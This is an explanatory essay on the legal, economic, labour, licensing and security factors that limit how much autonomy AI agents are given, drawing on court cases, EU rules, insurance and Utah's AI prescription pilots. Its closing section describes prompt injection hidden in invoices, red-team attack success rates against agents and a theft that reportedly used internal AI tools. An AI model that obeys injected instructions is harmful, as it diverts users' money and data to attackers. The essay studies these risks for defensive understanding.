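Negligence law matters more when someone other than the agent's operator loses the money. If an accounting firm runs the agent and its client loses the $40,000, the client can argue that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. This is nearly the review formula, with everyone's losses included in *L*. If courts applied the test perfectly, the firm could drop a check without being found negligent once the check was no longer worth its cost. But a court sees only the payment that went wrong, and skipping a $5 check looks careless next to a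 $40,000 loss. Firms may therefore keep some checks mainly because they would look bad without them.

The client's easiest way to sue the developer would be under product liability, which requires proof that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not proof of carelessness. However, product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not money sent to the wrong account. In this example, most of the loss therefore falls on whoever deployed the agent.

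### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling against a deployer concerns a chatbot that only answered questions. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called that argument "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

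Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the tribunal's decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its agent thoroughly might win a similar case.

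Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them, often being rejected within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. In the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the company blames the employers that used its software. US employment law covers an employer's "agent", meaning anyone acting on the employer's behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. As *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains, she reasoned that the software allegedly took part in decisions instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

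The case is far from a final decision. Lin preliminarily allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination in May 2025 and rejected most of Workday's objections to newer claims in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse the larger class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

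If Mobley wins, suppliers could have a reason to make their products less autonomous. Chang would hold a supplier liable when its software significantly influences the decision, but not when the supplier only provides a database. A supplier could then reduce its risk by selling a tool that sorts applications and leaves every rejection to a person.

Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain targets of lawsuits either way and advises them to keep meaningful human review. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. The threat of lawsuits hasn't stopped them from using AI, though it may have affected how many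 let it reject applicants without human review.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can act on other companies' websites. A federal judge found in March 2026 that Comet had probably entered password-protected Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon paused the order. If the judge's reasoning holds, a user's permission won't be enough to let an agent into the user's account when the website's owner forbids it.

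Banks can refuse agents too, and they could lose money if customers demand refunds. Fortune's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase announced in October that it blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. The bank cited security, but it also warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

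### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone who develops an agent commercially or sells one under their own brand counts as its manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by its defects, even without proof of carelessness. A contract with the victim can't remove this liability.

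*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the manufacturer also remains responsible for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. This rule suits agents because their behavior can change after the sale. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without such rules, an injured person might have to explain why a model with billions of parameters made a particular mistake.

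But the directive covers death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, and only individuals can claim. The company that lost $40,000 could not claim under it. The directive matters much more for an agent that gives medical advice or controls a home's heating. The developer of such an agent has a new reason to restrict it, while a clinic that buys a medical agent may worry less because the patient can claim from the developer. Overall, the directive could either increase or reduce agents' autonomy.

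The rules will also take effect at different times in different countries, because each has to pass its own law. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government hadn't sent its bill to parliament by December 4. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the center-right argued that the AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, claims for lost money depend mainly on contracts and each country's negligence law.

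### What insurance can and can't do

A company that can't predict its liability can pay an insurer to take it on. Ordinary business policies didn't use to mention AI, so by default they often covered harm it caused. Insurers began to change this in late 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses. Berkley's exclusion extended to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

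Insurers can handle one very expensive mistake more easily than thousands of smaller ones that happen at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for in a year. But if 10,000 companies run the same AI model, one fault could produce 10,000 claims in a week.

An insurance exclusion increases what an agent's user could lose, so companies may let the agent do less even though it is as capable and reliable as before. It is unknown how many companies have restricted their agents for this reason. Many exclusions also don't affect the invoice example, because companies insure against payment fraud under crime or cyber policies, often with low limits.

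Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The policy can pay when a system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and tests. Insurers could also limit agents' autonomy, for example by requiring a company to cap its agent's payments or keep a person involved in large ones.

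An insurance premium turns an uncertain loss into a known cost. Suppose a company's agent makes 3,600 payments a year and an uncaught error costs $50,000. If the agent errs once in 20,000 payments, the company will lose an average of $9,000 a year. An insurer that adds 50% for its expenses and profit would charge $13,500. Reviewing every payment at $5 would cost $18,000, so the company should insure the agent and drop the review. But an insurer that knows little about the agent might assume one error in 5,000 payments and charge $54,000. The company would then keep its reviewer, even though the agent was good enough to work alone.

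Insurers can also gather evidence faster than their customers, by pooling their records. By the earlier rule, it takes about 60,000 error-free payments to be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 20,000. The company would need almost 17 years to make that many payments, but an insurer with 100 such customers would see them in two months. The pooled record wouldn't rule out a rare fault that affects all the customers at once, so the insurer would still have to cap what it pays or hold a lot of money in reserve.

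### Laws that require a person

A legal duty to involve a person remains even if agents get better and insurance gets cheaper. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Examples include refusing a loan or dismissing a worker. Companies can automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, they must usually let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

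Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for signs of trouble, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be aware that they may trust the system too much. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

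Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action an agent takes. It might be enough for someone to monitor the agent and be able to stop it, so even the observer level (L5) on Feng and colleagues' scale may be legal for some systems. But when a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

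Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on August 2, 2026. But the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So European companies that supervise their agents today aren't doing it because of Article 14, unless they are preparing early. Even once the high-risk rules apply, they probably won't cover the invoice agent, and no EU law requires a human to make routine payments.

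### A limit or just a signature?

The cost of a human-review rule depends on what counts as a review. Suppose a bank decides 100,000 loan applications a year and pays its reviewers $60 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each application would cost $1 million a year, while spending five seconds would cost about $8,300. A rule that requires ten-minute reviews could be a serious obstacle to automation, but one that accepts five-second reviews hardly limits the agent.

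Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and European court rulings suggest that a company can't safely comply by having someone click "approve". In 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam considered Uber's deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice.

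Courts see few of these decisions, though, and even sincere reviewers often do badly. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and the analysts in its trial usually followed the agent's advice. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green also warned that such policies can make faulty systems seem acceptable.

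A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still take the blame for them. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver was careless. But federal investigators also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers, whose job was to watch a car that usually needed no help.

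A clerk who approves 300 payments a month may be the obvious person to blame if a forged invoice gets paid. Blaming the clerk doesn't normally protect the employer from a civil claim, because employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. But it can protect managers from criticism, and the clerk's approval can make the company look careful to a regulator. A company might therefore keep requiring that approval long after the clerk has stopped catching errors.

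### When the manufacturer accepts liability

Clear liability can also encourage delegation, because people may hand over a task more readily if they know someone else will pay for mistakes. For example, Mercedes-Benz, which began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was driving. The system drove the car in heavy traffic on certain highways at up to 60 km/h, later 95. Drivers could watch a film but had to be ready to take over within about ten seconds.

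This gave drivers a freedom that Tesla's Autopilot users didn't have. But Drive Pilot worked in few places, and accepting liability didn't make up for that. In January 2026 Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship sedan, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to build.

Autopilot spread much further, even though Tesla told drivers that they were responsible. Many of them relied on it too much anyway, so people don't always wait for someone else to accept liability before they delegate. The warning didn't fully protect Tesla either. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

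AI developers have accepted some liability for their products. Microsoft, for example, has promised since 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot assistants produce. A promise to refund every wrong payment an agent makes would be harder to afford. If each error costs $1,000, the promise would cost the developer an average of $10 per payment with an agent that is 99% reliable, which is probably more than the developer could charge for the work, and 10 cents with one that is 99.99% reliable. Developers will therefore probably offer such guarantees only once their agents are reliable, so a customer could reasonably treat the offer as evidence of reliability.

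## Can unions and professional licenses keep work from agents?

A developer that promises to pay for its agent's mistakes removes one reason for caution, but the promise doesn't help where a contract or a law reserves the work for people. A union can bargain with an employer to keep people in certain jobs, or lobby the state to require it. A licensing law makes it illegal for anyone without a license to do the work, so a clinic can't let an agent prescribe drugs even if all its doctors and patients agree.

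Unions and professional licenses both hold down *P*, the level of autonomy that people allow, and neither weakens automatically when agents improve. If a contract guarantees a clerk's job until 2030, the guarantee holds even if an agent can process invoices perfectly. Where these barriers apply, they are some of the best evidence for the willingness view, but they cover a fairly small part of the work that agents could do.

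### How many workers have this protection?

In 2025, 10.0% of US employees belonged to a union, about half the share in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). In the private sector, only 5.9% were members. Unions represented 11.2% of all employees, because some contracts also cover nonmembers. Government licenses are more common. About 35 million workers, or 21.6%, held one in 2025, according to the bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

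| Occupation | Represented by a union | Holding a license |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 11.2% | 21.6% |
| Computer and mathematical | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Transportation and material moving | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Legal | 8.5% | 59.8% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 13.5% | 71.3% |
| Education, training and library | 35.9% | 48.3% |

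Fewer than one in five office workers have a union or a professional license to protect them, even assuming that nobody has both. Among programmers and other computer workers, the share is at most about one in nine. The share who are actually protected is probably lower, because a union contract may not mention automation and some people hold a license that their current job doesn't require. The invoice clerk in the earlier example most likely has neither a union nor a license.

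In Sweden, about two-thirds of employees belong to a union and collective agreements cover nearly nine in ten. But Swedish unions have generally accepted new machines in return for help with retraining, so strong unions don't necessarily slow automation. In Germany, an elected works council can hold up technology that could monitor employees until the employer and the council reach an agreement. But in January 2024, a Hamburg labor court let a company permit ChatGPT without its council's consent, because employees used it through their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there.

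### What unions have won

US unions won their clearest victory over automation on the docks. In June 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using software to check trucks in and out without union labor. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike that October. They went back after three days with a promised raise of about 62% over six years, but the two sides didn't settle the automation dispute until January 2025.

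The contract, which members approved by a huge majority in February 2025, runs until September 2030. It keeps an existing ban on equipment that works with no human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes, but press accounts reported that they have to add a worker for each one. A terminal therefore can't save much on wages, which removes much of the reason to buy the cranes, though it might still want one that stacks containers more tightly. Hospitals that considered Sedasys, the sedation machine, had a similar problem when they also had to pay for an anesthesia professional.

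The West Coast dockworkers' union, by contrast, accepted employers' right to automate in a 2008 contract in exchange for better pay and benefits, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. The machines and the work are much the same on both coasts, so the difference is good evidence that a lack of permission alone can limit automation. But the ILA's strikers were only about one in 3,300 US employees, and they had unusual power because employers can't move the port of New York to a place without a union.

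The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have mostly tried to get laws passed. At their urging, California's legislature voted in 2023 to require a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then a similar one in 2024. The company Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, not because of union pressure.

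Hollywood's unions won rules that limit how studios use AI but don't ban it. After a 148-day strike in 2023, screenwriters got a contract that barred studios from counting AI's output as a writer's work or making writers use AI. Studios also had to tell writers if material they gave them came from AI. Writers could still choose to use AI if the studio agreed. Actors, who struck for 118 days that year, won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and get paid for them. Studios that wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

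A union can save a job without keeping an agent from doing most of the work. The writers' contract mainly protected their pay and credit. It didn't limit how much of a script a willing writer could delegate, so a writer could in principle have given an agent a great deal of autonomy and still received the full fee.

AI has also come up in labor disputes in 2026. In January, almost 15,000 nurses went on strike at three hospital systems in New York City, mainly over pay, staffing and safety. They also wanted limits on AI, and their union reported that the new contracts include some. In South Korea that month, Hyundai's union said it wouldn't let a single humanoid robot into the company's plants without an agreement. Neither dispute was mainly about software agents, but Hyundai's plans show a common weakness of union power, because the company intends to use its robots first at a non-union plant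 in Georgia, in the US.

Office work is even easier to move than car production. If a unionized company promised to keep its invoice clerks, a competitor could still use an agent for the job, or the company's suppliers could buy the service from a firm that never employed clerks.

### What licensing laws forbid

Licensing laws also bind companies without unions or even employees. They have applied to software for decades, and states have enforced them very unevenly.

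In August 2025, Illinois restricted AI in therapy. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is to protect people from unlicensed or unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The state regulator, IDFPR, explains in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that nobody may use AI to make therapeutic decisions, but licensed professionals may use it for administrative and supplementary support. An agent can therefore schedule a therapist's appointments but can't treat the patient. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

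The Illinois law has gaps. It exempts peer support and religious counseling, as levon003 (2025) points out in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*. It targets services that offer therapy, but many people tell a general-purpose chatbot about their problems. The maker of the therapy app Ash stopped offering it in Illinois and complained to users there that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving other chatbots free to do harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the law could well push some people from products designed for therapy to chatbots that weren't.

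Every US state also restricts who can practice law. Definitions vary, but applying the law to a particular person's situation usually counts as practicing, while publishing general information usually doesn't. An agent that reads a tenant's lease and recommends how to respond to an eviction notice could therefore be practicing law without a license.

In January 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, was practicing law without a license. Within months, the state legislature exempted software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban on the program. Licensing law had blocked a fairly simple product, but only until enough legislators wanted to allow it.

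In 2023, the company DoNotPay planned to use an earpiece to let AI tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. Its founder dropped the plan after warnings that he could go to jail. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had settled. If courts accept that argument, developers may make chatbots refuse many legal questions that they now answer.

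### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah's Office of AI Policy, by contrast, can adjust a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026, it allowed the company Doctronic to start renewing prescriptions with AI. A patient chooses one of about 190 drugs, answers questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. State officials told Fortune (2026) that the program could cut costs, keep patients from running out of medicine and help rural areas with few doctors.

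The pilot is supposed to reduce physician review in phases. Doctronic's physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and review the next 1,000 afterward. After that, they check only random samples.

Many doctors objected. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. In its letter *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused, partly because a physician was still approving every renewal. The department also told reporters that the law hadn't required it to consult the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, says its members learned of the program from the news. Doctors in Utah had a licensing law on their side, but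 a small state office could still set it aside without asking them.

But setting aside the law hasn't yet produced much autonomy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information before renewing the rest (about 6% of all cases). The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious (about 9% of all cases). The physicians were Doctronic's own, and the sample was small.

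Doctronic's later figures were worse. It received 2,317 requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that journalists obtained. We don't know how many of the other patients gave up or needed a doctor. Volunteer clinicians who examined renewals for the state flagged 13 in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If those 13 came from about 600 renewals and were all real errors, the error rate was around 2%. By the earlier formula, a $5 review that catches 80% of errors would then be worth its cost if the average error does more than about $300 of damage. An error with a heart failure or diabetes drug can easily do more damage than that.

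Doctronic has completed few renewals, and they are spread over several groups of medicines, so it may also need a long time just to reach 250 in each. Slow progress doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is being stubborn.

### The acne pilot

Since October 5, 2026, Utah has also let a company called Nolla Health issue new prescriptions with AI, but only for acne treatments that adults put on their skin. The AI looks at photographs of the patient's face and a structured medical history, then chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how a physician's role shrinks as the year goes on:

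- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily, after the fact.
- From then on, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the physician starts as an approver (L4) and soon becomes an observer (L5).

The numbers of patients are small for such a big change. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and physicians notice every such mistake, there is still a 37% chance that they will see none among the first 100 patients. After 600 patients, that chance falls to about 0.2%, so the second stage should reveal a problem this common. But a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 is more likely than not to be missing from all 600. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since a bad choice usually does little harm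 and the patient can stop using it, but 600 patients would be much too little evidence for heart drugs.

The last stage matters most for the business. Nolla's starting price is $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each prescription, each review costs $5, about as much as the patient pays for a month. Checking one prescription in 20 would reduce the average to 25 cents per prescription. Requiring a doctor to review every prescription could therefore end a service like this without banning it.

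Utah also seems to have become stricter about liability. According to researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's terms cap damages and require patients to arbitrate disputes, although the company has malpractice insurance. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

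But a state can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system might count as a medical device and need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If the agency decides either system needs approval, it could stop a service that the state and its patients both want.

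Other states may follow anyway. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services directly. Utah has approved another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

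### Ways around a license

Most licensing laws restrict who may take responsibility for the work but usually let that person use any tools they like. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour might spend four hours writing a contract. If an agent drafts it and the lawyer reads it for 20 minutes, the lawyer's share of the cost falls from $1,200 to $100. The law still requires a lawyer, but one lawyer can handle 12 times as many contracts. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, similarly imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today.

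The signature may not show that anyone checked the work, either. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without checking that they existed. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The license gave the judge someone to punish, though only after the filing had reached the court. A lawyer who expects punishment will probably read more carefully than a tester clicking through permission prompts.

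Consumers can also do without a licensed professional if a chatbot's answers are good enough. People may generally represent themselves in court, and no law stops them from asking a chatbot what to write. Patients can ask one what is causing their rash.

That works for advice, but not when somebody else has to accept the result. A pharmacist won't hand over a prescription drug because a chatbot recommended it, and US courts generally won't let a company appear without a lawyer. Licensing is therefore a much stronger barrier to an agent that acts for people than to a chatbot that informs them. It is strongest where a pharmacy, court or land registry checks for a licensed person's approval before acting.

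### Do these rules protect the public?

Critics say, with some good evidence, that licensing mainly protects professionals from competition. A 2015 White House report found that licensing raises prices, and that most research doesn't find that it improves quality or safety. That year the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled, for driving out people who whitened teeth without a dental license. The court noted that most of the dentists' complaints were about the nondentists' low prices, and few mentioned possible harm to customers.

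Most of that research compared stricter and looser rules for human workers, so it offers little evidence about replacing them with software. One law can also protect both workers and the people they serve. Illinois said its therapy law would protect patients and "the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). The aim of protecting jobs doesn't make the concern for patients insincere. The law also reflects the reluctance about AI in mental health that Wheeler and colleagues found in their survey, but it takes the choice away from people who don't share that reluctance.

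The doctors in Utah had specific medical objections. Smith told the Associated Press that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them again after six months. Some drugs on Doctronic's list also require blood tests to use safely, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the AI can see the results. A doctor who wasn't worried about income could have made the same objections.

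But keeping people away from an agent can hurt them too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that trouble getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. His company sells a product meant to fix this, and about three months into the pilot the state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. In law, people who can't use an unlicensed adviser often have no adviser at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. An agent that makes more mistakes than a lawyer could still leave many of these people better off.

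One way to judge a rule is by what evidence would end it. Utah's pilots are fairly easy to defend on this test, because a physician's role is supposed to shrink as the AI builds a track record. The dockworkers' contract has no such condition, and the union openly wants to protect jobs. The Teamsters' proposal is harder to classify. The union argues that a human operator makes an autonomous truck safer, but an operator could become as complacent as some Autopilot drivers. The rule might then preserve the whole job while providing much less of the safety benefit.

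Illinois's law does badly on this test because it has no equivalent of Utah's stages, through which a developer could show that its chatbot is safe enough to work with less supervision. Unless the legislature changes the law, a chatbot could do better than human therapists for years and still be illegal. The law may be sensible while therapy chatbots are so new. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did, but researchers monitored its messages, and a waiting list is easier to beat than a therapist.

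## Do security fears limit what agents may touch?

A company can keep work from an agent without a law or a union contract, just by not giving it a password. The invoice agent may read and match every invoice perfectly, but if it can't log in to the bank, a person has to make each payment. A missing login reduces what Feng and colleagues call agency, but in practice it also reduces autonomy, because someone else has to do any step that needs the login. An agent with no data, credentials or payment rights can only give advice, however capable it is.

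Companies restrict what new employees can access too, but with an agent they also worry that an outsider may be able to take it over just by sending it a message.

### Instructions hidden in the work

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, an invoice could contain a sentence meant for the agent. A clerk who noticed it would probably find it odd and ignore it, but a language model receives its user's request and the invoice as one stream of text and has to work out which parts to obey. Good models usually get this right, but they aren't guaranteed to.

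Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a database ran something a visitor typed as a command. Programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

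Willison, the developer who doubted that permission prompts keep people safe, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. The invoice agent does all three. The company could stop it from emailing outsiders and let it pay only bank accounts that a person has already approved. The limit on accounts would have prevented the earlier $40,000 payment to the fraudster, but someone would have to approve every new supplier and every change of bank details.

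### Why a good average isn't enough

The review formula relies on *p*, the share of tasks the agent gets right, and assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. But an attacker can choose the task, so years of correctly paid invoices would give no warning that the agent could be hijacked. Suppose an agent resists 99.9% of hijacking attempts. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the successful attack, perhaps against every company that runs the same agent.

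The US government's AI Safety Institute demonstrated the problem in January 2025 with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. After testers developed new attacks for that agent, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Across five kinds of malicious task, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when testers could try 25 times.

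Newer models do much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. By the earlier rule for error-free tasks, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 240 such attacks would succeed. But if repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the 720 attempts are closer to 72 independent tests, and the success rate could be as high as one in 24.

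Real attackers also aren't limited to those scenarios. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Willison can think of an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, and he plans to run his own agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

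### How organizations restrict agents

The National Cyber Security Centre similarly tells developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to use non-AI safeguards to limit what it can do when that happens. For instance, a system that reads outsiders' emails shouldn't also control powerful tools. The research firm Gartner went further in December 2025 and advised companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future.

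Surveys show a lot of worry about agents, but they are a poor guide to how much access companies withhold. SailPoint sells software that controls who can access what, so it benefits from alarm about agents. In its 2025 survey, 96% of technology professionals considered agents a growing threat, yet 98% of organizations planned to use more of them within a year. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has less to gain from such alarm. In its survey that year, 81% of developers were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using agents, and 87% were concerned about accuracy.

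Employers that ban an AI product often later allow something similar under their own control. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in early 2023, then from 2024 gave about 200,000 employees its own AI assistant. Wired reported in February 2026 that the software company Valere had banned the agent OpenClaw and, about a week later, let its researchers try it on an old computer. The bans did limit staff, but JPMorgan's lasted less than two years. The bank still blocks outside agents from its customers' accounts, so it seems to object mainly to AI it doesn't control.

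Restricting access can also give an agent more autonomy. Developers can run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer that holds only the files the agent needs and has little or no connection to the internet. The agent can work there without asking for permission because it can't do much damage. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

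Sandboxing works well for programming, where most of what the agent needs fits inside the sandbox. A sales agent that has to read strangers' emails, look up customers and reply can't do its job from inside one.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company found that the thieves had prepared for months, using fake job interviews and a tampered download for developers. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance's internal AI tools then helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, which hold cryptocurrency.

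It isn't clear how much the AI mattered. The thieves had already spent months deceiving Binance's staff and might well have found another way in, though news headlines featured the AI as prominently as the fake interviews.

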